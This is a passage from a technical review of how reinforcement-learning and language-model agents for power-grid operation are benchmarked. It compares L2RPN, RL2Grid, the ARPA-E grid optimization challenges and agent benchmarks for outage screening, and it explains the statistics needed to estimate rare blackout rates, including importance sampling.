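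A completion rate of 0% therefore gives very little information about these agents, because one that survives four attacks in five gets the same result as one that survives none. To complete even one run in 100, an agent would have to survive 92% of attacks. Survival time is more informative here, although the agents' survival times differ by only a few attacks.

It is also unclear how well any agent could have done. Other researchers had chosen the five lines to keep the grid operable, and their best agent survived 64% of the month, or about 18 days and 36 attacks. But they used an older version of the 14-substation grid and reported the best of several training runs, while van der Sar and colleagues averaged all five of theirs.

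On the older grid, the best learning agent lasted more than 5.6 times as long as the greedy agent, so the greedy agent survived at most about 11% of the month. It survived 9% on the newer grid, which suggests that the attacks may have been about as hard to handle on both. If so, a better-trained agent might have lasted much longer in the 2025 experiment too.

Van der Sar and colleagues leave the question open. They cite another study in which losing certain lines made the network almost inoperable, and they suggest repeating their experiments with a more balanced opponent. An oracle like the one the organisers built in 2019 would have shown how many of the 56 attacks had a remedy.

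### Design choices that look different under attack

The survey's main purpose was to find out which features improve an agent, so van der Sar and colleagues changed one feature at a time. The next table gives results for PPO trained without attacks.

| Version of the agent | Runs completed, no attacks | Time survived, attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.6% | 4.7% |
| No rule for reconnecting lines | 80.8% | 2.4% |
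| Observes only the line loadings | 92.8% | 4.2% |
| Chooses from 9 actions instead of 133 | 27.0% | 5.4% |

A developer who saw only the middle column would probably remove the reconnection rule. Lines on this grid rarely disconnect without an attack, and by the end of training the agent used the rule less than once in 200 runs. Under attack, the agent needed it three or four times per run, and removing it halved the survival time.

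Of six sets of inputs, line loadings alone gave the agent its best result without attacks and its worst with them. A list of nine actions that experts had selected for robustness gave PPO, PPO* and the greedy agent their worst results without attacks but their best with them. A developer who tested only without attacks would therefore let the agent observe only line loadings and would reject the experts' list.

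The evidence is much stronger for the reconnection rule than for the other two choices. The three agents lasted five to eight hours longer with the short action list, which is less than the average time between attacks. All three improved, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but five training runs on one small grid are not enough to establish that nine actions are better than 133.

The highest activation threshold worked best for PPO* as well, although an agent under attack might be expected to benefit from acting early. A PPO agent trained and tested with a threshold of 80% lasted hardly longer than one that did nothing. These results are only weak evidence against prevention, because a low threshold gives a poorly trained network more opportunities to make a harmful change, and because van der Sar and colleagues rewarded their agents for spare line capacity without checking whether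 the grid could withstand the next loss.

The final experiments combined the best features from each test. This combination completed 94% of runs without attacks, and a different combination, chosen for the test with attacks, survived 8.6% of the month. The greedy agent did better than both, but it took about 190 times as long as the baseline PPO agent to choose an action, and on a larger grid it could not simulate every action in time.

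### RL2Grid, a common set of tasks

Results are hard to compare across papers because competition entrants used different inputs, action lists and weeks of data. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), whose team included researchers from MIT and from grid operators such as RTE, offers a standard set of 39 tasks on seven grids. The agent changes the topology in 32 of the tasks and generation in the other seven. The topology tasks range in difficulty from 50 available actions to more than 73,000. Each run lasts a month, and the main measure is the survival rate, the share of the month that passes before a blackout.

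Four of the seven grids, which account for 24 of the 39 tasks, have an opponent that cuts lines at random. The other three have only planned maintenance.

Marchesini and colleagues tested three common learning algorithms on four of the grids. They also added a simple rule, an activation threshold of 95%, and in some tests a second rule that restored the original topology in quiet periods. The table shows the best survival rate on each grid when agents could choose from 50 topology actions.

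| Grid | Opponent? | Best survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | No | 0.99 |
| 36 substations | Yes | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | No | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, with batteries | Yes | 0.28 |

These figures do not isolate the harm done by the attacks. Agents lasted longer on the 118-substation grid with an opponent than on the one without, but the grid with an opponent also has batteries and a different set of demand points. The benchmark also includes a 36-substation grid with and without an opponent, which would allow a closer comparison. The experiments covered only the version with an opponent, although anyone can now test agents on the other.

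Marchesini and colleagues ranked actions by how long the grid survived "in normal conditions" after each one, so the easier tasks, like the competition agents' short lists, may lack actions that help only after a particular line loss. The harder levels restore these actions but also give the agent thousands more to choose from.

Another 64 tasks add safety constraints. One version penalises unserved demand and the splitting of the grid into separate parts, and the other penalises overloads and the line disconnections they cause. Neither includes the N-1 rule, so an agent can satisfy both while the grid is one line loss away from a cascade. Even without that rule, a version of PPO designed to satisfy the constraints performed poorly on the 14-substation grid and often exceeded the permitted limits.

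Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge the missing rule and argue that future environments should test N-1 security exhaustively, use adversaries tailored to the agent, or do both, instead of relying on random opponents. RL2Grid makes agents easier to compare, but Marchesini and colleagues do not treat surviving its opponent as proof that an agent keeps the grid secure.

### A survival rate of 98.43%

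Papers published in 2026 report much higher survival rates than these. *Learning to Run Power Networks* describes an agent that uses tree search, as the 2022 competition winner did. It survives 98.43% of the steps in month-long runs on the 14-substation grid, compared with 10.5% for the do-nothing agent.

The paper does not mention an opponent, and its results make it almost certain that none was active. It also tested a PPO agent based on the combined design from the 2025 survey, and that agent survived 91.8% of the steps. Van der Sar and colleagues had measured 96.9% for that design without attacks, but only 8.6% for their best combination under attack. The 98.43% was therefore very probably measured on a grid that lost lines without warning only through overloads.

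Without attacks, this grid no longer separates good agents from very good ones. The greedy agent in the survey had already completed every run. Conditions differed between the two studies, since the do-nothing agent lasted twice as long in the survey. Still, the greedy agent's simple search was clearly a strong competitor, and the 2026 paper leaves it out of its comparison. The 98.43% is also an average of the best results from four training runs, which tends to overstate the agents' typical performance.

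The paper's design advice deserves more caution than its survival figure. It recommends that agents observe only line loadings and keep a large list of actions, partly because unusual arrangements may be necessary "during extreme contingencies", but its test probably contained none. In the survey's attacked runs, agents that observed only line loadings did worst, and agents with the shortest list of actions did best. A tree-search agent might behave differently from PPO, but only a test with line losses could show whether the advice holds during extreme contingencies.

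### Five weeks of testing

In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) present an agent that uses a neural network to predict how heavily loaded the lines will be after each possible action, then chooses among the most promising actions. They tested it on three grids, with five unseen weeks on each. The 14-substation and 36-substation grids had no opponent, though the 36-substation grid had maintenance. The 118-substation grid, from the 2023 competition, had an opponent that could cut up to three lines at once.

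| Grid | Attacks? | PPO baseline, average steps | New agent, average steps (out of 2,017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | No | 1,679 | 2,017 |
| 36 substations | No | 1,391 | 1,774 |
| 118 substations | Yes | 113 | 435 |

With so few weeks, a single blackout can change the average a lot. On the 36-substation grid, the new agent survived 8,871 steps in total, which it could have reached by completing four weeks and blacking out on the third day of the fifth. The PPO baseline survived 6,954 steps. The difference of 1,917 steps is less than one week, so one week's outcome could account for all of it.

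On the grid with attacks, the new agent lasted almost four times as long as PPO, which Dogoulis and Cordy report as a 284% improvement. But it averaged only 435 steps, or 36 hours. Its five runs total 2,177 steps, so it completed at most one of the five weeks. A topology-only version of LJN's agent from the 2023 competition averaged 718 steps, and by the same calculation it also completed at most one.

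Dogoulis and Cordy conclude that their method improves robustness. Their results support this insofar as the agent delayed blackouts under attack, but they do not show that it could run the attacked grid for a week. The perfect result on the smallest grid is not evidence of how the agent handles unplanned line losses.

### Runs of less than 17 hours

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), a learned policy proposes actions, and a "safety shield" simulates each one and replaces it if a line would exceed its limit. Malik stopped every run after 200 steps, or 16 hours and 40 minutes.

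In ordinary conditions on the 14-substation grid, PPO survived an average of 164 steps without the shield and 188 with it. Doing nothing might have been better, since the do-nothing agent in the survey lasted almost 1,700 steps on average on the same grid, far beyond the point where these runs stop. Malik compares the two agents with a random agent protected by the shield, but not with a do-nothing agent.

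Short runs also leave out part of the daily cycle. A run that starts at midnight ends at 4:40 p.m., before the evening peak, so an agent can finish with a perfect record even if it leaves the grid in an arrangement that would have failed two hours later.

For the stress test, Malik forced a line outage in each of 20 runs. PPO without the shield failed within 50 steps on average, while the full system consistently reached the 200-step limit. This design has an advantage over a long run without attacks because every run shows how the agent responds to a line loss. It is a reasonable test of correction after one failure, but it covers only 20 outages and does not test whether an agent could handle another one the next day.

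Malik describes safety as an "invariant" that the shield enforces at every step, but the shield checks only the predicted flows after the proposed action, so it would allow the insecure 200 MW flow in the three-line example. The shield can stop the agent from causing an overload, but it does not make the agent prepare for a line loss.

### How the format changes the result

To show how much these choices matter, the table compares three hypothetical agents that survive 80%, 90% and 99% of line losses. It gives each agent's chance of completing a run in four formats, assuming that all losses are equally dangerous and that nothing else causes a blackout.

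| Format of the run | Line losses | 80% agent | 90% agent | 99% agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days without attacks | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 steps with one forced outage | 1 | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| One week with one attack a day | 7 | 21% | 48% | 93% |
| 28 days with two attacks a day | 56 | Below 0.001% | 0.3% | 57% |

One paper could accurately report a completion rate of 100% for the 90% agent, and another a rate of almost zero. All three agents look the same in a month without attacks. A month with 56 attacks separates the best agent from the other two, which look equally bad. The week with seven attacks separates all three most clearly, although an evaluator would need many such weeks to measure the differences.

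Real results are less regular, because some lines matter more than others and an agent's response to one loss can leave it worse prepared for the next. Still, a survival rate means little unless the paper also reports the length of the run and how many line losses the agent faced.

### Reasons for leaving attacks out

Researchers have good reasons to begin without attacks. Random attacks make results noisier, so it is harder to tell whether a new reward or network design has helped. *Learning to Run Power Networks* similarly uses a small grid to isolate the effect of each design choice before moving to larger networks. Attacks can also make a test so hard that all agents fail early, as in the 2025 survey, and such results give developers little guidance.

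*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* uses the attack-free test as a first filter, because an agent that cannot run an undisturbed grid is not worth testing on a harder one. This is reasonable for ruling out agents that fail badly, but the study's results show the risk of using the filter to choose the best agent. In tests without outages, one agent completed every scenario and another completed 87.5%, the lowest share of any agent. In tests with outages, the second agent lasted longer than the first.

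Conclusions from a small, undisturbed grid may also not hold on larger ones. On RL2Grid's 14-substation grid, all three learning algorithms did better when they waited in quiet periods than when they restored the original topology. On each of the three larger grids, all the algorithms did better with restoration. Two of those grids had attacks and one did not, so grid size may matter here as well as the loss of lines.

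The evidence is mixed on whether training with attacks takes more computing. In the hierarchical study, agents needed five to ten times as many runs to finish learning when there were outages. In the survey, training on a fixed number of decisions took about two hours or less with an opponent and six to eight hours without one, because attacked runs ended early and contained fewer uneventful steps. Testing under attack takes less computing than training because it needs no retraining, so a team without the resources to train with attacks can still test its finished agent against them.

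Tests with and without attacks can both be defended as realistic. Line losses are rare on real grids, so a month with 56 of them greatly exaggerates their frequency, and a test with none may be closer to an ordinary month. But a real operator has to keep the grid ready for a loss even in an ordinary month. The hierarchical study accordingly calls its version without outages "less realistic".

Researchers can keep the month without attacks and still test an agent's readiness for line losses by simulating them, as Omnes and colleagues did for the 2020 agents. On the 14-substation grid, testing the loss of each of the 20 lines at every step would take about 161,000 simulations for a completed month. The agent's ordinary survival rate could still be compared with those in earlier papers, and readers would also learn how often losing a single line would have caused an overload.

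## Benchmarks that score a fixed list of failures

An evaluator can list the line outages that matter and check every one, instead of drawing outages at random. The US Department of Energy's research agency, ARPA-E (Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy), used this design in its Grid Optimization Competition. The first edition, Challenge 1, ran from 2018 to 2019. Entrants submitted software that planned the output of every power station on a grid, and the organisers scored each plan against a list of outages that came with the problem.

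### Planning for every listed outage

The task is called security-constrained optimal power flow. Optimal power flow means finding the cheapest way to run the power stations while meeting demand and keeping lines and voltages within their limits. The security constraints require the grid to also stay within those limits after each listed outage.

Aravena, Molzahn and colleagues (2022) give the history of the method in *Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow*, an overview by organisers and the three leading teams. The engineer T. Dy-Liacco proposed the security constraints after a wrongly programmed relay blacked out the northeastern United States and Ontario in 1965. J. L. Carpentier, who had formulated optimal power flow in France, later estimated that a three-hour failure there in 1973 cost the country at least as much as 50 years of savings from cheaper dispatch.

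Challenge 1 split the work between two programs. Code 1 received the grid, the demand and the list of outages, and had to return a base plan within 10 or 45 minutes, depending on the category. Code 2 then calculated the state of the grid after each outage, with a limit of two seconds per outage. Operators normally need only the base plan and good reason to believe it is secure, but the organisers needed Code 2's results to score the plan.

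Code 2 had little freedom, because Challenge 1 assumed that only automatic controls respond to an outage. If a power station fails, for example, the others make up the lost power in preset proportions:

p_g,k = p_g + α_g · Δ_k

Here p_g is the planned output of generator g, p_g,k is its output after outage k, Δ_k is the size of the adjustment and α_g sets the generator's share of it. A generator that reaches its maximum stays there. Nobody splits a substation or redispatches a generator afterwards, so a plan is secure only if it can already withstand the outage. Challenge 1 tested prevention, whereas an L2RPN agent could earn almost full marks by finding a remedy at the last moment.

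### The price of an overload

The score was a cost, so lower was better. ARPA-E's *SCOPF Formulation GO Comp 20181130* (2018) defines it as

c = Σ c_g + δ · V₀ + ((1 − δ) / K) · Σ V_k

where c_g is the cost of running generator g, V₀ is the penalty for any violations before an outage, V_k is the penalty after outage k, and K is the number of listed outages. The weight δ is described by ARPA-E (2018), in the scoring rules, as the assigned probability that no outage occurs. The outages share the remaining weight equally, however often each one happens on a real grid.

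The penalties covered overloads and any mismatch between the power entering and leaving a point on the grid. They were low for minor violations, higher for moderate ones and extremely high for the rest. A plan with a small overload therefore scored slightly worse than one without. In Grid2Op, by contrast, an overload carries no direct penalty but may end the run.

A solution that broke a voltage limit, arrived late or was unreadable received a poor fallback score instead of a penalty specific to that failure. The organisers calculated the fallback score from a preset operating point. Aravena and colleagues note that a good algorithm could therefore rank low if its code was unreliable.

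### Four outages checked, or one drawn each day

The three-line grid shows how this scoring works. The city needs 200 MW. Power costs $40 per megawatt-hour from the distant station and $60 from the local generator. The four listed outages are line A, line B, line C and the local generator. The list omits the distant station because no plan could survive losing it. For simplicity, each line has the same limit before and after an outage, although Challenge 1 allowed higher limits afterwards.

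The cheap plan takes all 200 MW from the distant station. The secure plan takes 20 MW from the local generator, just enough to keep line B within its limit if line A fails.

| Outage | Highest line loading, cheap plan | Highest line loading, secure plan |
|---|---|---|
| Line A | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Line B | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Line C | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Local generator | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Suppose each megawatt of overload costs $1,000 an hour and δ is 0.5. The cheap plan costs $8,000 an hour to run. It overloads B by 10 MW in one of the four outages, which adds 0.5 / 4 × $10,000 = $1,250, for a total of $9,250. The secure plan costs $8,400 and has no penalty, so its total is lower.

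If an evaluator instead drew one of the four outages at random each day for a week, the cheap plan would have a 13% chance of never facing the loss of A. It would then look as safe as the secure plan and cost less. It would also have a 24% chance of facing that loss three or more times. Two entrants with identical plans could therefore get very different results. Using a fixed list removes this luck, so any difference between two scores comes from the plans.

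Random draws are less likely to find a plan's failures when the list is longer, because most outages are harmless. *ARPA-e Grid Optimization Competition, SCOPF Overview* (Coffrin, 2019) describes a competition grid with 2,312 buses (connection points) and 995 listed outages, of which only eight affected the best plan found. If a plan failed on exactly those eight, one random outage a day for a week would have only a 5.5% chance of revealing the problem. An opponent that chooses dangerous lines more often would find it sooner.

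However, averaging over a long list can hide a failure that the list was meant to expose. If the example list had 13 outages and only the loss of A caused an overload, the cheap plan's penalty would fall to $385, and the plan would beat the secure one. With 995 outages, the penalty would be about $5. ARPA-E's steep price for large violations reduces this problem, but accepting a smaller overload in a single outage can still cost less than preventing it.

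The evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting the worst outage separately, since the list already contains the result. For the cheap plan, the worst result is a loading of 1.11 after the loss of A. The N-1 reward that Omnes and colleagues designed similarly gives most of the weight to the most dangerous outages.

The penalty also measures only the first overload, so it counts the 10 MW on line B but not the 200 MW that customers would lose in the cascade.

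### Results on grids of up to 30,000 buses

The competition's grids had between 500 and 30,000 buses, compared with 118 substations in the largest L2RPN editions. Coffrin mentions a grid with 30,000 buses and 10,810 listed outages, for which the full problem would have about 1.5 billion decision variables. The final event had 352 problems, with 20 scenarios on each of 17 synthetic grids and four on each of three real ones. The organisers ran every entry on the same hardware, with 144 processor cores.

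Of the 27 teams, gollnlp came first, with the best-known solution to 58% of the problems. On the others, its cost was on average 0.15% above the best with the 10-minute limit and 0.21% above it with the 45-minute limit. GO-SNIP came second, with the best-known solution to 20% of the problems, and GMI-GO came third, with about 5%. All three teams ranked the outages and concentrated on those that seemed to affect the base plan most. This works because so few outages matter, as in Coffrin's example.

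A gap of 0.15% is a much finer comparison than L2RPN could make with 24 weeks and random attacks. But the gap combines generation costs with penalties, so it doesn't show whether the better plan was cheaper or safer. The best-known solution is also only the best that any entrant found. Aravena and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring gave teams no reason to prove how far their plans were from the true optimum. A later event on Challenge 2 problems suggests that this distance may be small. Teams could use any hardware with no time limit, but only two of the 62 scenarios with new solutions improved by more than 1%.

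### How the later challenges changed the score

Challenge 2 replaced cost with market surplus, which is roughly the value of the electricity customers receive minus the cost of supplying it. Half of the Challenge 1 prizes had gone to teams whose software came consistently close to the best solution, but ARPA-E (2020) based all four Challenge 2 divisions on the surplus itself. ARPA-E also changed the time limits to 5 and 60 minutes.

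The way scores were combined also changed. Challenge 1 used a geometric mean, so a 1% improvement counted equally on a small grid and a large one. The 2020 rules for Challenge 2 still mention a geometric mean, but ARPA-E's *Challenge 2 Trial Event 2 Results.xlsx* defines a team's score as the sum over scenarios, with a minimum value for each. A sum gives more weight to grids where more money is at stake, usually the larger ones, so an entrant could gain more from a slightly better plan for one huge grid than from a much better plan for a small one.

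Later challenges also resembled real grid operation more closely. Aravena and colleagues list corrective controls, line switching, flexible demand and several time periods among the features of Challenges 2 and 3. Two of the four Challenge 2 divisions still prohibited switching.

Sixteen teams competed in the Challenge 2 final in 2021. According to ARPA-E's *Challenge 2 Final Event Results.xlsx*, GravityX won the most prize money, $600,000. Artelys, which later entered the 2023 L2RPN competition, won $360,000. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *ARPA-E Grid Optimization (GO) Competition Challenge 3* reports that Mississippi State University won the largest prize in Challenge 3.

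### Failures that a list leaves out

Each Challenge 1 scenario covered a single moment, so, like the N-1 reward, it did not test whether the grid would stay within its limits as demand changed in the hours after an outage.

A list of single outages also doesn't cover sequences of failures. If A fails under the secure plan and B fails an hour later, C has to carry 180 MW, 38% more than its limit. An evaluator could list pairs of outages too, but the 10,810 outages in Coffrin's largest example make more than 58 million pairs. At two seconds per check, the single outages would take six hours and the pairs 3.7 years. Even a complete list of pairs would leave out the operator's actions between the two failures, which may determine whether the second one causes a blackout.

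The list may also omit dangerous single outages. The grid with 995 listed outages has 3,013 lines and transformers, so the list covers at most a third of them. L2RPN's ten attackable lines have the same weakness, although the ARPA-E list was usually much longer and many of the grids in the final event were new to the entrants.

### Language models searching for dangerous outages

Since 2026, researchers have also used lists of outages to test language models that can call engineering software. These tests cover the studies engineers carry out before making a decision. The grid does not change while the model works, and the model does not operate it, so the tests measure only analysis.

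The pilot test in *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) has an agent search for pairs of outages that would cause the worst overloads. The grid has 39 buses and 46 lines and transformers that can fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs. The agent may calculate the exact effect of only 80 pairs, and must then submit a ranked list of up to 20. It has tools that estimate which pairs are dangerous, so the test largely measures how well it chooses which pairs to check.

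The benchmark calculates all 1,035 pairs and compares the agent's list with the true worst 20. The main measure counts a pair only if the agent both checked and submitted it, so lucky guesses are excluded. The table gives averages over eight versions of the grid with different demand and generation.

| Agent | Pairs checked | Share of the worst 20 checked and submitted | Severity of the worst pair found, as a share of the true worst |
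|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ranking by line loading | 80 | 51.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% | 90.3% |
| Random choice | 80 | 7.9% | 93.2% |
| Command-R | 19 | 1.9% | 95.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1.3% | 83.0% |

The simple ranking picks pairs of lines that are heavily loaded before they fail. It beat every language model, even though the models could have called the same ranking as a tool and checked its top 80 pairs. Qwen3.5 did hardly better than random choice. Its results were exactly the same as those of a script that used a different tool, a quick estimate of the flows after an outage.

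Command-R instead failed because it formally submitted a list in only one of the eight runs, although it found 13.1% of the worst pairs. Missing submissions matter if an engineer is waiting for a report, but they are weak evidence of the model's ability to find dangerous outages. None of the language models tried to make the grid safer by redispatching, but a script that did so reduced the average severity of the worst 20 pairs by 7.7%.

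Mylonas and colleagues also define a "false-safe" rate, the share of dangerous pairs that an agent fails to report with evidence. In the pilot, 52 pairs count as dangerous but the agent can submit only 20, so even a perfect agent would miss 62% of them. Evaluators would need to let agents submit more pairs before using this rate to judge whether an agent is safe. The pilot also uses a simplified calculation that ignores voltage.

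### Near-perfect scores with the right tools

Newer models with access to a solver do very well on easier questions about outages. In *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026) assembled 519 tasks from eight benchmarks to test their company's system, Grid Studio, against others. Fifteen of the tasks are questions about single outages, adapted from PowerAgentBench-SS. Half of the score depends on evidence that the agent ran the correct study on the correct version of the grid.

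| System | Tools? | Score on the 15 single-outage tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grid Studio | Yes | 100% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 sol | Yes | 100% |
| Claude Code | Yes | 91.0% |
| GPT-6.1 sol | No | 41.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | No | 36.1% |

GPT-6.1 sol more than doubled its score when it could write and run code, so a test of the model alone would greatly underestimate what an engineer could do with it. But these tasks do not repeat the search for dangerous pairs with only 80 checks, so a perfect score on them does not mean that GPT-6.1 sol would beat the simple ranking in that search.

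Huang and colleagues also turned RL2Grid into seven questions about named pairs of outages, such as which pair causes the highest line loading. Every system with tools answered all seven correctly. The original RL2Grid requires an agent to keep a grid running for a month, so success on these questions is no evidence that a model could do that.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with 41 types of task that include screening a grid for dangerous outages, switching lines after an outage and scheduling generators so that the grid survives any single loss. A program recalculates the physical result of each answer and ignores the agent's explanation. On cases the agents had not seen, Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 0.995 out of 1, Cursor with Composer 2.5 scored 1.000, and OpenCode with a free DeepSeek model scored 0.973. The networks have only a few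 buses, and the scores are so close to 1 that they barely distinguish the best agents. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), a companion to the Mylonas benchmark, covers studies of how a grid behaves during a disturbance, which Grid2Op leaves out.

Exact checking also depends on the checker being right. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, all three agents correctly identified the section of a network that contained a fault, but the benchmark marked them wrong. The evaluation program had incorrectly calculated which sensors would detect the fault, and its reference solution contained the same error, so the benchmark's internal tests passed. Trashchenkov now treats a failure shared by every agent as a reason to inspect the task, though the task may simply be hard.

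## What 24 simulated weeks can say about rare failures

A grid operator considering one of these agents would want to know how many blackouts to expect per year. The competitions' main evidence is how each agent did in 24 simulated weeks. The 2021 winner, xd_silly, completed 16 of them. If the weeks were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its true completion rate would run from 47% to 82%. The agent could therefore be failing in anywhere from about one week in five to just over half of them.

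Completing all 24 weeks would not have ruled out a weekly failure rate of nearly 12%, or about six blackouts a year. If an agent fails each week with probability p, its chance of completing all 24 is (1 − p)²⁴, which is still 5% when p is 11.7%. By the "rule of three", the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is approximately 3/n.

Comparing two good agents takes even more data. An evaluator would need about 430 weeks for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between completion rates of 90% and 95%.

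### Winter weeks and the rest of the year

The 24 weeks also varied considerably in difficulty. Marot and colleagues reported that seven of the eight weeks xd_silly failed were also among the eight that the runner-up failed. If every week had been equally hard, two agents with eight failures each would have shared fewer than three on average, and the chance of sharing seven or more would have been about 1 in 5,700.

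The shared failures were all in the colder months. The 2020 test had two weeks from each month, according to Marot and colleagues, and judging by the scenario names, the 2021 test probably did too. If so, xd_silly completed one of the eight weeks from November to February and 15 of the other 16. Its overall completion rate of two thirds is outside the confidence intervals for both periods, which are 2% to 47% for the cold months and 72% to 99% for the rest of the year.

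### Three hundred years without a failure

A reasonable order of magnitude for the reliability an agent would need is fewer than one major failure per century. Keith Bell, quoted in the UK Energy Research Centre commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), puts the number of major power outages at one or two a year worldwide. Spread over nearly 200 countries, that is roughly one per country every 100 to 200 years. The estimate is rough because countries differ greatly and a game over in L2RPN can be much smaller than a national blackout.

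Under the rule of three, showing this with plain sampling takes about 300 simulated years without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 years.

One computer could simulate 300 years in about two weeks. That period contains about 32 million five-minute steps, and the 2020 competition allowed 37 milliseconds per step. But the result would hold only if the simulated years contained the same kinds of failure as real ones, at the same frequency. The competition organizers did not try to match real frequencies, since their simulations included an attack on a line about once a day.

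### Outages per year and failures per outage

The evaluator can handle the frequency of outages separately from the agent's response to them. For each line i, let λ_i be the number of unplanned outages per year and q_i the probability that the agent loses the grid after such an outage. The expected number of blackouts per year is then

F = Σ λ_i · q_i

The competition provides evidence about q, and the grid operator's outage records provide λ. An evaluator can cut lines as often as convenient during the test and adjust for the real outage frequency afterwards.

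In the 2021 results, xd_silly completed 16 weeks and had a blackout in each of the other eight, surviving about 132 days in total. At about one attack a day, it faced roughly 132 attacks and failed after about 6% of them, with a confidence interval of 3% to 12%. The table converts this rate into yearly figures for the ten attackable lines.

| Outages per line | Outages per year on ten lines | Expected blackouts per year | 95% range |
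|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| One a year | 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| As in the competition | 365 | 22 | 11 to 42 |

The same agent would cause 22 blackouts a year at the competition's attack rate, but about one every 20 months if each line failed once a year. Both figures depend on several assumptions, so neither is a forecast for a real grid.

The estimate assumes, first, that an attack caused every blackout. Suppose that one of the eight blackouts would have happened anyway because of rising demand. One such failure in 132 days is 2.8 a year, however rarely lines fail. The other seven blackouts would add 0.5 a year at one outage per line, so the total would be 3.3 instead of 0.6, more than five times as high. Marot and colleagues say that many of the failures followed an attack, but they do not give a cause for each one.

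The calculation also pools the seasons, which makes the agent look better than it was. Because xd_silly failed early in most of its cold-weather weeks, it ran the grid for only about 24 days between November and February, compared with 108 in the rest of the year. It failed seven times in the colder months, after about 29% of attacks, and once in the rest of the year, after about 0.9%. Real outages would continue through the winter whether or not the agent had just failed. If ten outages a year were spread evenly over the months, the expected number of blackouts would be 1.0 instead of 0.6. Pooling runs that end at the first failure gives too little weight to the conditions in which the agent fails fastest.

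A third assumption is that the agent faced 132 attacks. If the competition's server cancelled attacks during maintenance, as the published code does, the agent faced fewer and failed after a larger share of them.

### Reweighting line by line

An average failure rate is also misleading if the lines the opponent attacks most often are not the ones that fail most often in reality. The next table combines the 2021 attack probabilities for lines P, Q and R from the earlier example with invented failure rates and outage records.

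| | Line P | Line Q | Line R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks in the test | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Agent fails after losing the line | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Real outages per year | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Blackouts per year | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the test, the agent would fail after 6.4% of attacks. Multiplying this average by the 2.7 real outages a year gives 0.17 blackouts a year, or one every six years. Summing line by line gives 0.05, or one every 20 years. The average overstates the risk here because the opponent concentrates on P, which is dangerous to lose but rarely fails. If P were the line with two outages a year, the average would understate the risk.

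The 2021 test was too small for this correction. It had 132 attacks, or about 13 per line, so an agent that survived all 13 on a line could still have a 21% chance of failing after the next one.

An evaluator could collect the missing data much faster by forcing outages than by waiting for them in ordinary running. If ten lines each fail once a year, fewer than one blackout per century means that the agent must survive at least 999 outages in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3,000 outages without a failure, about as many as would occur in 300 years of ordinary running. Starting each test at the moment of the outage and following it for four hours would take only 144,000 steps, compared with 32 million to simulate all 300 years. The evaluator has to take the starting states from the agent's own ordinary running, so that an agent that leaves the grid exposed is tested in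 that condition. Blackouts that occur without an outage, or long after one, need a separate test.

### What outage records contain

National statistics include quite different kinds of outage. *Electric Power Annual 2010 Data Tables* (2011), a US government publication, counts 3,477 automatic outages of alternating-current circuits in the contiguous United States in 2010. Of these, 1,433 were momentary, lasting less than a minute, and 2,044 were sustained. A momentary outage can begin and end between two steps of Grid2Op, so it has little in common with an attack that lasts hours. If an agent's failure rate came from long attacks, an evaluator who applied it to both kinds of outage instead of only the sustained ones would overstate the yearly number of blackouts by 70%.

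The mix also varies by region. Sustained outages made up 65% of automatic outages in the western states and 37% in Texas. These figures are old, and because they are regional totals, they do not show how often a particular line fails. The tables also report outages per 1,000 circuit miles, which matters because longer lines are more exposed to weather.

There were 10,642 planned outages, about three times the number of automatic ones. Many unplanned failures must therefore occur when the grid is already missing a line, a combination that the 2021 test may have left out.

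Outage rates also change. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*, from the body that monitors grid reliability in Texas, reports that outage rates on the state's 345- and 138-kilovolt lines improved in 2025. An evaluator who keeps λ and q separate can update λ without retesting the agent, as long as the agent and the grid stay the same.

The formula doesn't work when one cause removes several elements at once. *State of Reliability* (2025), the yearly assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), reports that the number of events in which human error disconnected transformers fell in 2024, but the number of transformers lost in these events rose significantly. Two events took out three transformers each and one took out six. In the previous four years, no such event had involved more than two. Counting the largest event as six separate outages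 would be a serious mistake, because an agent that can handle the loss of any one transformer may have no remedy for the loss of all six. The sum needs a separate term for each common cause, with its own frequency and test.

### Sampling dangerous cases more often

Even with forced outages, most tests are uneventful, because most lines are harmless to lose at most times of day. Importance sampling reduces the waste. The evaluator draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality and then gives each one a smaller weight:

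estimate = (1/n) · Σ fail(x_k) · p(x_k) / s(x_k)

Here x_k is the k-th test case, fail(x_k) is 1 if the agent loses the grid and 0 otherwise, p is the case's real probability, and s is the evaluator's probability of drawing it.

Suppose that one in 1,000 real outages is the loss of line A during a winter evening peak, and that the agent fails in half of those cases but survives every other outage. Its true failure rate is then 0.05% per outage. An evaluator who draws 1,000 outages at their real frequencies has a 61% chance of seeing no failures.

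Now suppose the evaluator makes half of the 1,000 tests winter-evening losses of A. About 250 of them end in a blackout. Each blackout has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 gives the correct 0.05%, with a margin of error of about 0.005 percentage points. Plain sampling would need about 670,000 tests to be as precise.

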